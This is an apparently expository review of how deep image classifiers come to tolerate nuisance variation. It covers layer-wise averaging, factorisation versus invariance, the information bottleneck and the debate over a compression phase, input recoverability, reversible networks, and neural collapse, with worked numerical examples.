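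Here f is the layer's features, and the denominator is the typical squared distance between two different pictures. In trained networks, the ratio D/G fell steadily from layer to layer. Before training, deeper layers were no less sensitive to warping than earlier ones.

Part of the change came from the filters. In a version of VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother during training. A perfectly uniform filter averages its neighbourhood, so these layers had learned a form of pooling. The rest came from combining channels, the outputs of different filters. For example, adding the responses of filters that detect the same edge at different angles gives some tolerance to rotation. When Tomasini and colleagues shuffled the connections between channels but left each filter intact, D/G still fell with depth, but by less.

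For each unit they studied, Cadena and colleagues searched for a set of pictures that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the unit's average response above 90% of its maximum. The pictures found for all 256 units in a middle layer of a trained VGG-19 were more varied than those found for units in a copy of the network with random weights. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, whatever the grid's position or angle. Comparable layers in ResNet-50 showed far less invariance to phase even though it was trained on the same task, so learning the same labels doesn't produce the same invariances in every architecture.

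Data augmentation is a more direct way to teach invariance. During training, the network also sees altered copies of each picture, such as cropped or recoloured ones, with the original label. (Contrastive training uses such copies as its pairs of views.) To see what this does, consider a single output w·φ, where φ is the feature vector and w the classifier's weights, trained with a squared-error loss towards a target y. Suppose that the alterations add a random change δ to the features, with mean 0 and covariance Σ. The average loss over the altered copies is

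$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w\cdot(\phi+\delta) - y)^2\right] = (w\cdot\phi - y)^2 + w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

The last term penalises the classifier for responding to the alteration. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking δ, which makes the features more invariant, or by making w orthogonal to δ, which leaves the alteration in the features but stops it from affecting the output. A classifier trained on recoloured pictures may therefore still represent colour in its penultimate layer.

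### Noise does not average out

If layer-by-layer averaging explains why deep layers stop registering low-level changes, the response to these changes should weaken gradually with depth, and it should weaken somewhat even in untrained networks. The weakening should also be limited to changes that the layers or the data augmentation average over.

Sensitivity to warping falls gradually from layer to layer, but only in trained networks. Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet lost some information in its later layers, so architecture can contribute to the loss. But architecture alone doesn't produce the tolerance of warping that Tomasini and colleagues measured.

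Noise doesn't fit the pattern of gradual loss. Tomasini and colleagues found that sensitivity to white noise increased during training. Across a range of networks, better classifiers tended to have outputs more sensitive to noise. Both findings held when the training pictures contained a small amount of noise, so they aren't just due to training on clean pictures.

The rectifier causes this because averaging cancels noise only if positive and negative values balance, and the rectifier removes the negative ones. In the noisy photograph of smooth asphalt, an edge filter returned random values with a standard deviation of 0.11. After rectification, these values average about 0.045 instead of 0. Pooling them over 1,024 positions reduces the random fluctuation to about 0.002 but doesn't reduce the offset of 0.045, which is more than 20 times as large. A late unit that averages rectified edges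 therefore registers the noise.

Tomasini and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified task, training small networks to judge whether two bright pixels on an empty background were closer together than a set distance. From layer to layer, sensitivity to noise grew in proportion to A, the width of the region a unit responds to. Sensitivity to small shifts of the pixels fell as 1/A², or as 1/A in networks whose filters skip positions. Both measures are relative to the distance between different pictures, so the absolute response to noise may have grown more slowly.

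### Position and size become easier to decode

The main objection to this account is that, in recordings from monkeys, a decoder can recover an object's position more easily from later stages than from earlier ones. If layers averaged position away, it would be harder to recover from later stages. Changes in position are also the changes this account should explain best.

Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, reanalysed recordings from macaques viewing objects of varying size and position against complex backgrounds. They estimated how many dimensions of neural activity a linear decoder needs to fit a property within a set error. For size and for horizontal and vertical position, this number fell from the raw pixels to V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and fell again from V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the highest stage.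 An earlier analysis of how well decoders generalised on the same recordings had found the same order.

Information about some lower-level properties also reaches IT cortex. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* reports that activity patterns there reflect an object's overall luminance, area and aspect ratio.

One set of human brain scans seems to contradict the monkey data. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that, from early visual cortex to the front of the visual pathway, agreement between brain activity and a shape-based model fell from 18% to 10%, while agreement with a category-based model rose from −6% to 40%. But this method compares the overall similarity of responses to different pictures. If category comes to dominate those similarities, the share explained by shape can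 fall even if a decoder could still recover the shape.

The monkey results might have little to do with object recognition, because animals also need to know where things are. Networks trained only to categorise objects don't have to locate them. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, trained small networks to name digits and items of clothing surrounded by fragments of other objects. The networks were recurrent, meaning later layers sent signals back to earlier ones, and they processed each picture in four steps.

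Linear probes could read each object's location, orientation and scale from every layer. Each property had two possible values, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes' average accuracy rose from 65.2% at the first step to 84.9% at the fourth.

Thorat and colleagues also showed that the networks used this information. When they replaced the feedback signal with one from a copy of the picture in which, for example, the object was in a different place, accuracy fell more than it did under a random disturbance of the same size. The networks were very small by current standards, and their feedback connections gave them a use for location that ordinary classifiers may not have. However, Thorat and colleagues point to an earlier network without feedback, trained only to recognise objects, that also contained such information.

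### Keeping the nuisance in separate directions

Position can stay decodable without disturbing recognition if position and identity lie in different directions of feature space, like the central bird and the flankers in the later layers of Jaffe and colleagues' networks. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, call this factorisation and distinguish it from invariance. Let $V_p$ be the variance that one property, such as pose, produces in the features, and let $V_{\text{all}}$ be the variance from all the properties together. Let $V_{p|\text{other}}$ be the part of $V_p$ that lies in the directions where the other properties vary most. Then

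$$\text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{V_p}{V_{\text{all}}}, \qquad \text{factorisation} = 1 - \frac{V_{p|\text{other}}}{V_p}$$

Suppose pose accounts for 8 of 20 units of variance, and 0.8 units of that pose variance lie in directions along which the other properties vary. Invariance is then only 0.6, while factorisation is 0.9. The features change a lot with pose, but mostly in directions that a decoder for object identity can ignore.

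Lindsey and Issa used recordings from V4 and IT cortex to test whether this separation helps recognition. They rotated the average responses to different objects into the directions along which responses to a single object varied. The amount of variation within and between objects stayed the same, so invariance was unchanged, but a decoder identified objects much less accurately.

They then measured factorisation and invariance in the penultimate layers of many artificial networks. For each of 100 scenes, they made ten variants by changing the object's pose, ten by changing the camera's viewpoint, ten by changing the background and ten by changing the lighting. The trained networks factorised all four properties more strongly than an untrained ResNet-50 did. They were also typically more invariant to background and lighting, but less invariant to pose and viewpoint. Training therefore seems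 to increase the factorisation of pose and viewpoint without increasing invariance to them, which fits the results from monkeys and recurrent networks.

Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that factorisation scores are high partly because layers have many dimensions. In a layer with 2,048 features, a random direction has on average about 2% of its squared length in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so a property that varied in random directions would score about 0.98. Comparing trained networks with an untrained one only partly solves this problem, because training can also change how many dimensions the features effectively occupy.

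### Colour, noise and blur

The lighting results are the closest this experiment comes to testing low-level image statistics, because Lindsey and Issa produced the lighting variants by randomly changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Separation therefore extends to colour statistics, but in this case it comes with greater invariance, and the features respond less to colour relative to everything else.

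This result does not necessarily mean that the networks erase information about lighting. The invariance score is a share of the total variance, so the score for lighting rises if the response to pose grows, even when the response to lighting stays the same. The lighting changes were also modeled on the standard augmentations for self-supervised training. Some of the tested networks had been trained this way, so their invariance may reflect that training rather than a general effect of depth.

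Noise is harder to explain by separation. Rectified noise produces an offset that tends to raise many edge responses together, giving it a consistent direction that a classifier could in principle ignore. Schneider and colleagues recovered accuracy by correcting means and spreads, which suggests that such systematic shifts do matter. Tomasini and colleagues found that the outputs of better classifiers were more sensitive to noise, so at the noise levels they tested, at least some of the effect lay in directions that the classifier uses.

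Lindsey and Issa did not vary blur, but the eight-pixel row suggests how it would affect the pooled response. Averaging each pixel with its left neighbour spreads the bar's edge over two pixels and leaves the pooled response at 1.25. In a row of alternating 0s and 5s, the same blur removes the pattern and reduces the pooled response from 2.5 to roughly 0. Blur therefore weakens the response to fine texture much more than the response to large shapes, and averaging over positions does not correct this difference. Many objects have a characteristic texture, so blur probably also changes some of the features that identify the class, which would make it difficult for a network to separate blur from class.

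## The information bottleneck account

Averaging over positions helps explain why deep layers tolerate a stretched digit, but not why they would tolerate noise or blur. The information bottleneck account covers all three changes. If training on labels leaves little besides what predicts the label, any variation that doesn't help predict it should disappear from the late layers.

### Counting information in bits

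The entropy H(x) of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely pictures has 2 bits. H(x|z) is the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. The mutual information of x and z is the difference between the two:

$$I(x;z) = H(x) - H(x|z)$$

Suppose half of a set of pictures are noisy, so that whether a picture is noisy has an entropy of 1 bit. Features that always reveal whether a picture is noisy share 1 bit with that property, and features from which it has been erased share 0 bits. At 0.5 bits, the best possible decoder is right between 75% and 89% of the time. Conversely, if a probe reads a balanced yes-or-no property with 80% accuracy, the layer holds at least 0.28 bits about that property. Hermann and Lampinen's decoders were about this accurate on single bits from the half of the input that their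 network did not use.

The data processing inequality limits how much information later layers can contain. If a network computes the features z₂ from z₁ alone, then I(x;z₂) ≤ I(x;z₁), and the same holds for information about any nuisance. Information can therefore stay constant or decrease from layer to layer, but it can't increase. Networks such as ResNet-50 have connections that carry features around some layers. Achille and Soatto (2017) point out in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that the inequality still applies in these networks from one whole block of layers to the next.

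Let x be a picture, y its label and z a layer's features. The features are sufficient if I(z;y) = I(x;y), meaning that they keep everything the picture reveals about the label. They are minimal if no other sufficient features have a lower I(z;x). Naftali Tishby and colleagues turned these two requirements into a trade-off in 1999. In the form that Achille and Soatto use, the bottleneck objective is to minimise

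$$H(y|z) + \beta\, I(z;x)$$

The first term penalises uncertainty about the label. The second penalises all the information the layer retains about the picture, and β sets the penalty per bit.

In a small example, a "picture" consists of four independent coin tosses. One is the label and the other three are nuisances. The table shows the objective's value for three possible layers.

| What the layer keeps | H(y\|z) | I(z;x) | Objective, β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 2 |
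|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four bits | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 8 |
| The label bit only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

β sets the penalty for each bit of information a layer keeps about the image. At β = 0, a layer that keeps everything does exactly as well as one that keeps only the label. At β = 0.1, the best layer keeps the label and discards the rest. At β = 2, the penalty for keeping even the label exceeds the reward, so the best layer keeps nothing.

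### From minimality to invariance

Achille and Soatto proved that a sufficient representation has room for nuisances only if it holds more information than the label requires. Let n be a nuisance that is independent of the label, and suppose that the features depend on n and y only through the picture. By the data processing inequality, the features can't share more with the pair (y, n) than with the picture:

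$$I(z;x) \ge I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n)$$

The equality splits the shared information into what z reveals about n and what it reveals about y once n is known. Because y and n are independent, knowing n cannot reduce what z reveals about y, so I(z;y|n) ≥ I(z;y). For sufficient features, I(z;y) equals I(x;y), which gives the bound:

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y)$$

In the four-bit example, I(x;y) is 1 bit. A sufficient layer that keeps 1 bit in total can therefore hold no information about the nuisances, and one that keeps 2.5 bits can hold at most 1.5 bits about them. For instance, it could keep the label, one nuisance bit, and a second nuisance bit that it blanks out in a random half of the pictures.

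The bound requires the layer to be sufficient. A layer that kept one nuisance bit and lost the label would also hold 1 bit in total, but all of it would be about the nuisance. For a classifier that makes mistakes, the safe version of the bound subtracts I(z;y), the label information the layer retains, instead of I(x;y).

The bottleneck explanation of blindness combines this result with a claim about training. Training minimises I(z;x), a lower I(z;x) forces out nuisances, and the late layers therefore end up blind. (A theorem about classifiers trained on a single kind of image relies on similar reasoning, and contrastive training has its own version of the objective, in which a second view takes the place of the label.)

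Inferring that a layer keeps less information about nuisances because it keeps less information overall is sound when the layer is close to minimal, meaning it keeps little beyond what classification needs, but weak otherwise. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits, while naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10. A layer could discard 99.9% of the photograph's bits and still have room for over 1,000 bits about nuisances, and recording whether the photograph is noisy takes at most 1.

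The bound also does not determine which nuisances the network discards first. Achille and Soatto show that for any sufficient layer, some nuisance accounts for nearly all the spare bits, but this nuisance covers everything in the picture apart from the label. The spare bits might therefore describe pose and background but not noise, or the reverse. The bound does not apply to a property that was correlated with the label in training, as gender was with hair colour in Uselis and Oh's photographs of faces.

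### What ordinary training rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), Achille and Soatto call the two parts of the bottleneck objective "cross-entropy" and "regularizer". The regularizer is an extra penalty on I(z;x). Ordinary training omits it, which is equivalent to setting β = 0. As the four-bit example shows, a network that keeps the whole image can then reach the same loss as one that keeps only the label.

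Any compression therefore has to come from somewhere else. Achille and Soatto suggest two possible sources, narrow layers and noise during training, such as dropout, which switches off units at random. They also argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, limits how much the weights record about the training data, and that this limits the information in the features. These are reasons to expect some compression, but whether ordinary networks show it is an empirical question that researchers have disagreed about since 2017.

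### The dispute over a compression phase

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked both kinds of information in small networks during training. The inputs were 4,096 patterns of 12 zeros and ones, each with a yes-or-no label, and the layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination of bins occurred.

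The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the data. In a much longer second phase, their estimated information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this fall, which they called compression, to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed compression was largely why deep networks perform well on new data, but noted that the finding needed checking on larger problems.

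Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with tanh units. When they switched to rectifiers, which most image classifiers use, the second phase disappeared from the hidden layers. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and with other ways of estimating information.

A single unit with four equally likely inputs (−2, −1, 1 and 2) shows why. Suppose training increases its weight from 0.5 to 5. The table uses 30 bins between −1 and 1 for the tanh unit's output and 100 bins between 0 and 10 for the rectifier's.

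| Unit | Weight | Outputs | Bins used | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits |
| tanh | 5 | −0.999999996, −0.9999, 0.9999, 0.999999996 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rectifier | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| Rectifier | 5 | 0, 0, 5, 10 | 3 | 1.5 bits |

The estimate for the tanh unit drops by half because the larger weight pushes its outputs into the two outermost bins. The four outputs still differ, however, so a precise enough decoder could recover the input every time. The rectifier erases the difference between −2 and −1 at both weights, so no compression phase appears.

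Saxe and colleagues also challenged the proposed cause of compression. They found that networks trained on the full dataset at every step compressed about as much as those trained on random batches. Compression also did not reliably accompany good performance on new data, since some networks generalised well without compressing and others overfitted despite compressing.

In one experiment, they trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the correct answer and 70 were irrelevant. Total information about the input showed no compression phase, but information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones. This supports a modest version of the bottleneck account, in which training suppresses information the task does not need even if the layer's total information about the input does not fall.

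But the suppression that Saxe and colleagues measured did not erase the information. To obtain finite values, they calculated the information as though each unit's output contained random noise with a standard deviation of 1, although the network itself had none. Under that assumption, a unit that multiplies an irrelevant input of standard deviation 1 by a gain g carries ½ log₂(1 + g²) bits about it, which is 1.66 bits for a gain of 3 and 0.06 bits for a gain of 0.3. Without the added noise, a decoder could recover the input exactly at either gain.

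### Information or clustering

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the fall in the original experiment could not have been a fall in mutual information. A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same input. If it uses strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information between a layer and the input is infinite when the input varies continuously. When the input comes from a finite list, the mutual information equals the entropy of the list for almost any weights. For the 4,096 patterns, that is 12 bits before, during and after training. The paper's estimates settled at this value once the bins were narrow enough.

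They then added noise to the hidden units during both training and use. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 hides feature differences much smaller than that, so the information becomes finite and can change. In a noisy version of the original network, the information in the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, as the features of inputs from the same class drew together. When a penalty on the weights stopped tight clusters from forming, the compression almost vanished, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

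According to Goldfeld and colleagues, the binned estimates had been tracking this clustering all along. Features occupy fewer bins when they are clustered than when they are scattered. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis that builds on the original study, credits this work with clarifying the geometry behind compression. Neural collapse concerns the same geometry.

The estimates can also fail in the opposite direction. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit in a network that classified handwritten digits, but nearly all of the 10,000 test images still had a unique combination of bins in the hidden layers. The estimate therefore stayed flat throughout training, even though in the later layers, distances within classes had become smaller than distances between classes.

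*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) defended a weaker form of the compression claim. Saxe and colleagues had used one fixed range of bins for each rectifier network, although the largest activations could differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so some layers might have had all their values in the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead set the bins separately for each layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct values.

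With this method, some rectifier networks compressed and others did not, depending only on their random starting weights. The average over 50 networks had no distinct phases. Penalizing large weights, a common practice, made compression much stronger. Only compression in the output layer was associated with better performance on new data. The results show that saturation isn't necessary for compression, but they don't resolve Goldfeld and colleagues' objection, because adaptive bins also measure how finely a layer separates its inputs.

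Recent theoretical work has not restored the original claim. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a different objective, partly because I(z;x) is constant or infinite in deterministic networks. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings about compression to the sensitivity of the estimators.

### Networks with finite information

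Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided infinite values without adding noise by studying networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has at most 1,024 possible states, so it holds at most 10 bits. Reliable estimates still need many more pictures than states. With 10,000 test pictures, they could trust the estimates only for layers of up to about ten units. In wider layers, nearly every picture has its own state, so the estimate reflects the number of pictures.

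Across 375 networks trained on four datasets, most of the measured layers ended training with at least 25% less information than their maximum. In one network for handwritten digits, the last hidden layer finished with only slightly more than 3.3 bits, the amount needed to identify one of ten digits. Its states had mostly merged into ten patterns, one per class.

The network was right 96.8% of the time, which implies that the layer held at least 3.0 bits about the digit. Achille and Soatto's bound then leaves little more than 0.3 bits for slant, thickness and every other nuisance combined. The layer therefore nearly erased the nuisances, at least those that vary within the test pictures.

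It is doubtful how far the result extends to ordinary classifiers. A penultimate layer with 512 real-valued features can hold far more information than ten binary units, and the binary network used to illustrate the CIFAR-10 results was right only 53% of the time. Compression also had no consistent link with accuracy, as the rank correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86 across architectures and datasets. Nothnagel and Geiger note that a layer can lose information because it has dropped what is irrelevant or because it has failed to learn the task.

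### Reconstructing the input

Researchers can avoid estimating mutual information by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from a layer's activations. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023) trained such decoders at several points during the training of ResNet and VGG classifiers. The reconstruction error stayed about constant at first, then fell, and finally rose. The rise was clearest in layers near the output and barely noticeable in layers near the input.

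This higher reconstruction error looks like the compression phase, and it appeared in networks with rectifiers. But it shows only that these decoders recovered less of the image. Squared error over all pixels is also a poor measure of how much the features retain about a single nuisance variable, such as noise level. A decoder might still estimate the noise level from features that no longer let it reconstruct the image.

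In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they fitted a linear decoder that used the layer's output at one position to reconstruct the small patch of input the filters read there. At the first layer whose filters span more than one position, the decoder recovered almost all of the patch's variance. At the last such layer, it recovered only 10% to 40% in seven of the nine networks.

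If learning caused this loss, layers with random weights should lose much less. In 10 of 13 networks, including four trained on CIFAR data, the trained weights allowed less recovery than random ones. But the average differences were small, ranging from 10 percentage points less recovery to 4 points more. The number of directions the patches occupied, relative to the layer's number of outputs, predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. Much of the loss therefore comes from the architecture and the inputs that reach the layer.

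Even the loss in a single layer may be smaller than it looks. Neighbouring patches overlap, so information missing from the output at one position may be present in the output next to it. Wider, nonlinear decoders also recovered more than the linear decoder wherever a layer had fewer outputs than input directions, so part of what the linear decoder missed was still present in entangled form.

A late layer can also pass on nearly all the information it receives and still contain little information about the image. In VGG16, recovery at the last layer was 98% after training on CIFAR-10 and 75% after training on CIFAR-100. Spiridonov and colleagues attribute this difference to the layer's inputs rather than to how the trained weights process them.

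### A classifier that keeps everything

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested whether good classification needs any loss of information in the convolutional layers. They built a network that can run backwards from its last convolutional layer to the original picture. Each block splits its features into two halves, a and b, and computes

$$(a,\ b) \rightarrow (b,\ a + F(b))$$

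where F is a small stack of learned filters and rectifiers. If a = 3, b = 2 and F(u) is the larger of 0 and u − 1, the output is (2, 4). To reverse the step, take b = 2 from the first half, compute F(2) = 1, and subtract it from 4 to get a = 3. F does not itself have to be reversible. Where an ordinary network would discard positions to lower the resolution, i-RevNet moves their values into extra channels.

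One version of the network had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a comparable ResNet, though it used 181 million weights to the ResNet's 26 million. A second version with 29 million weights had an error rate of 26.7%. Running this version backwards from its last convolutional layer recovered ImageNet pictures with a relative error of about 3 in a million. Information about every nuisance in the picture, including the value of each noisy pixel, was therefore still present after hundreds of layers.

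This refutes the idea that accurate classifiers must discard nuisances along the way, but it doesn't show that the penultimate layer keeps everything. After the last convolutional layer, i-RevNet averages each channel over all positions and applies a rectifier. Neither step is reversible, and the final classifier receives only the result. Averaging loses the exact arrangement of the noise, but the average can still reflect how much noise there is, as in the example of the rectified edge filter.

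Late layers of i-RevNet nevertheless behaved much like those of a ResNet. Jacobsen and colleagues fitted a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier to the features at each depth, and the accuracy of each rose with depth in both networks. The features of i-RevNet increasingly grouped pictures by class while keeping the information needed to reconstruct them.

Jacobsen and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes to a picture affected the features. In a typical example, 1,000 of the picture's roughly 150,000 independent directions of change accounted for 80% of the total response, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. A change along one of the remaining 140,000 or so directions therefore moves the features about 60 times less, on average, than an equal change along one of the first 1,000. This effect is recoverable, but it is small enough that a distance score could easily miss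 it.

### What kind of blindness the account supports

For ordinary classifiers, the evidence supports swamping better than erasure. Training often shrinks differences that the label does not depend on, and binned estimates count this as lost information. A probe can still detect a small difference if no step has removed it and the arithmetic is precise enough. Chelombiev and colleagues mention an exception, saturated activations that are identical even in 64-bit arithmetic, where the information is actually lost. Entanglement is also possible. In i-RevNet, the exact inverse recovers every nuisance from the last convolutional layer, but a linear probe might not.

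A layer can still erase information if it has few states, contains built-in noise or sets many values to 0. But even a nearly minimal layer could respond to a change that was absent from training, because mutual information depends on which pictures occur. Suppose the training set has no noisy pictures, and a unit returns 0 for every training picture and 1 for any noisy picture. The unit holds no information on the training data, so a minimal layer could include it, but it would detect noise perfectly the first time a noisy picture appeared.

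## Neural collapse and the compression of the last layers

Goldfeld and colleagues traced the apparent compression in small networks to clustering, in which the features of inputs from the same class drew closer together. In the extreme case, the features of each class would shrink to a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how close standard image classifiers come to this state. They named the process neural collapse and described it with four properties, NC1 to NC4.

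### The four properties

Let $h_{i,c}$ be the penultimate features of the i-th training picture in class c, $\mu_c$ the mean of that class, $\mu_G$ the mean of all the features, and C the number of classes. Two covariance matrices describe the spread. $\Sigma_W$ measures how pictures scatter around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ measures how the class means scatter around $\mu_G$:

$$\Sigma_W = \underset{i,c}{\text{avg}}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \underset{c}{\text{avg}}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

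NC1 is the disappearance of within-class variability as training continues:

$$\Sigma_W \to 0$$

Under NC2, the class means, measured from $\mu_G$, become equally long and equally spaced:

$$\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

NC3 links the class means to the final classifier. If the columns of M are the centred class means and the rows of W are the classifier's weights for each class, the two matrices become the same up to scale:

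$$\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{M}{\|M\|_F} \to 0$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. NC4 describes the resulting decisions, in which the classifier simply picks the class with the nearest mean:

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\|$$

Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the final classifier minimises squared error or has the largest possible margin between classes.

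### Ten classes in 512 dimensions

The cosine in NC2 follows from the centring. With ten equally common classes, the centred means add up to zero. If each has length a and every pair has cosine ρ, the squared length of their sum is

$$10a^2 + 90a^2\rho = 0$$

so ρ is −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 96°. Ten vectors cannot all be further apart than this.

The ten vectors add up to zero, so nine of them determine the tenth, and they span only nine directions. In a penultimate layer with 512 features, the class subspace therefore has 9 dimensions and the residual subspace has 503. After complete collapse, the training pictures occupy ten points in the class subspace and do not vary in the residual subspace. The classifier's weights also lie in the class subspace, so none of the 503 residual directions affects the logits. Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network came close to this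 arrangement, since its first nine principal directions gave the same accuracy as all 512.

The usual measure of NC1 can miss variation in the residual subspace. Papyan and colleagues tracked

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$. The pseudoinverse is an ordinary inverse within the class subspace and zero outside it, so the measure ignores everything that happens in the residual subspace. Suppose the class means lie 10 units from the centre, and the pictures in each class vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the class directions and 1 along the residual ones. The measure is then 0.0008, which looks like almost complete collapse. The simpler ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which counts every direction, is 5.03. A nuisance could vary freely in the residual subspace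 of a layer that seems to have collapsed.

### How close ordinary classifiers come

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet architectures. In DenseNet, layers also receive the features of earlier layers directly. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the lowest test error. Every class had the same number of training pictures. They used no data augmentation and trained for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data).

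Most of these networks fitted their training data long before the last epoch. Papyan and colleagues call the remaining time the terminal phase of training, and in practice they dated it from the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet. The measures of all four properties kept moving towards their limits well into the terminal phase.

Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet it fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet. These figures are well below the 76% of an ordinary ResNet-50, probably because the networks were trained without augmentation and on a training set reduced to 600 pictures per class. The best-known evidence for collapse therefore comes from conditions that make it harder to generalise but favour collapse by making the training data easier to fit perfectly.

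### Why training leads to collapse

Changes to the features can still lower the cross-entropy loss after the network classifies every training image correctly. With ten classes, if the correct logit exceeds each of the other nine by $m$, the loss for that image is $\ln(1 + 9e^{-m})$. The prediction is correct for any positive $m$, but the loss falls from 0.37 at $m = 3$ to 0.0004 at $m = 10$.

A network could increase these leads indefinitely by scaling up its weights. Weight decay limits this by penalising the sum of the squared weights, so training favours features that give a large lead with small weights. Features do this best when the class means are far apart and every picture's features equal its class mean.

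A simplified model makes this precise by treating the penultimate features as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. The features and the classifier's weights then minimise

$$\sum_i \text{loss}(W h_i,\, y_i) + \lambda_W\|W\|_F^2 + \lambda_H \sum_i \|h_i\|^2$$

For fixed W, each picture's features affect only its own loss and its own penalty. The sum of the two is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, which depends only on the label. All pictures of a class therefore get the same features, which is NC1. Several groups have proved that the class means are also equally spaced at the optimum.

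In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out that this model ignores the input. It therefore predicts collapse even when the labels are random. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) cites an experiment by Mixon and colleagues in which this happened. A network that collapses randomly labelled pictures has memorised them, because the pictures in each class have nothing special in common. Collapse on the training set is therefore not evidence that a network has learned which properties are nuisances.

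Experiments on networks that predict numbers rather than classes, such as a person's age from a photograph, support the role of weight decay in collapse. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found that the features in several of the last layers collapsed onto as many directions as there were numbers to predict, but only when the networks were trained with weight decay.

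### A proof for deep networks, and its conditions

Real networks compute their features from images, and weight decay also penalises the weights that do this. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that this penalty becomes negligible in some very deep networks. The theorem covers ResNets, in which each block adds a correction to its input, and transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

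The argument rests on splitting a large change into many small ones. Suppose each of L blocks multiplies a number by 1 + a/L. Together they multiply it by about $e^a$, but their squared weights add up to only

$$L\left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2}{L}$$

For a = 1, the penalty is 0.1 with ten blocks and 0.01 with a hundred. A deep enough network can move the features of every training image to the best position with almost no penalty, so the features behave as if they were unconstrained.

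The theorem assumes that all classes are equally common, that no two training pictures are identical, and that the network uses layer normalisation, which gives each picture's features a fixed mean and spread. Under these conditions, every optimal network is approximately collapsed, and its distance from complete collapse shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√L.

This version of the theorem requires blocks with a single layer of weights. If blocks have two layers, as in ResNet-18, splitting the change no longer makes the weight penalty vanish. The proof then works only if the strength of the penalty on these blocks decreases as the network gets deeper. If the strength is constant, there are datasets for which even the best network does not approach collapse.

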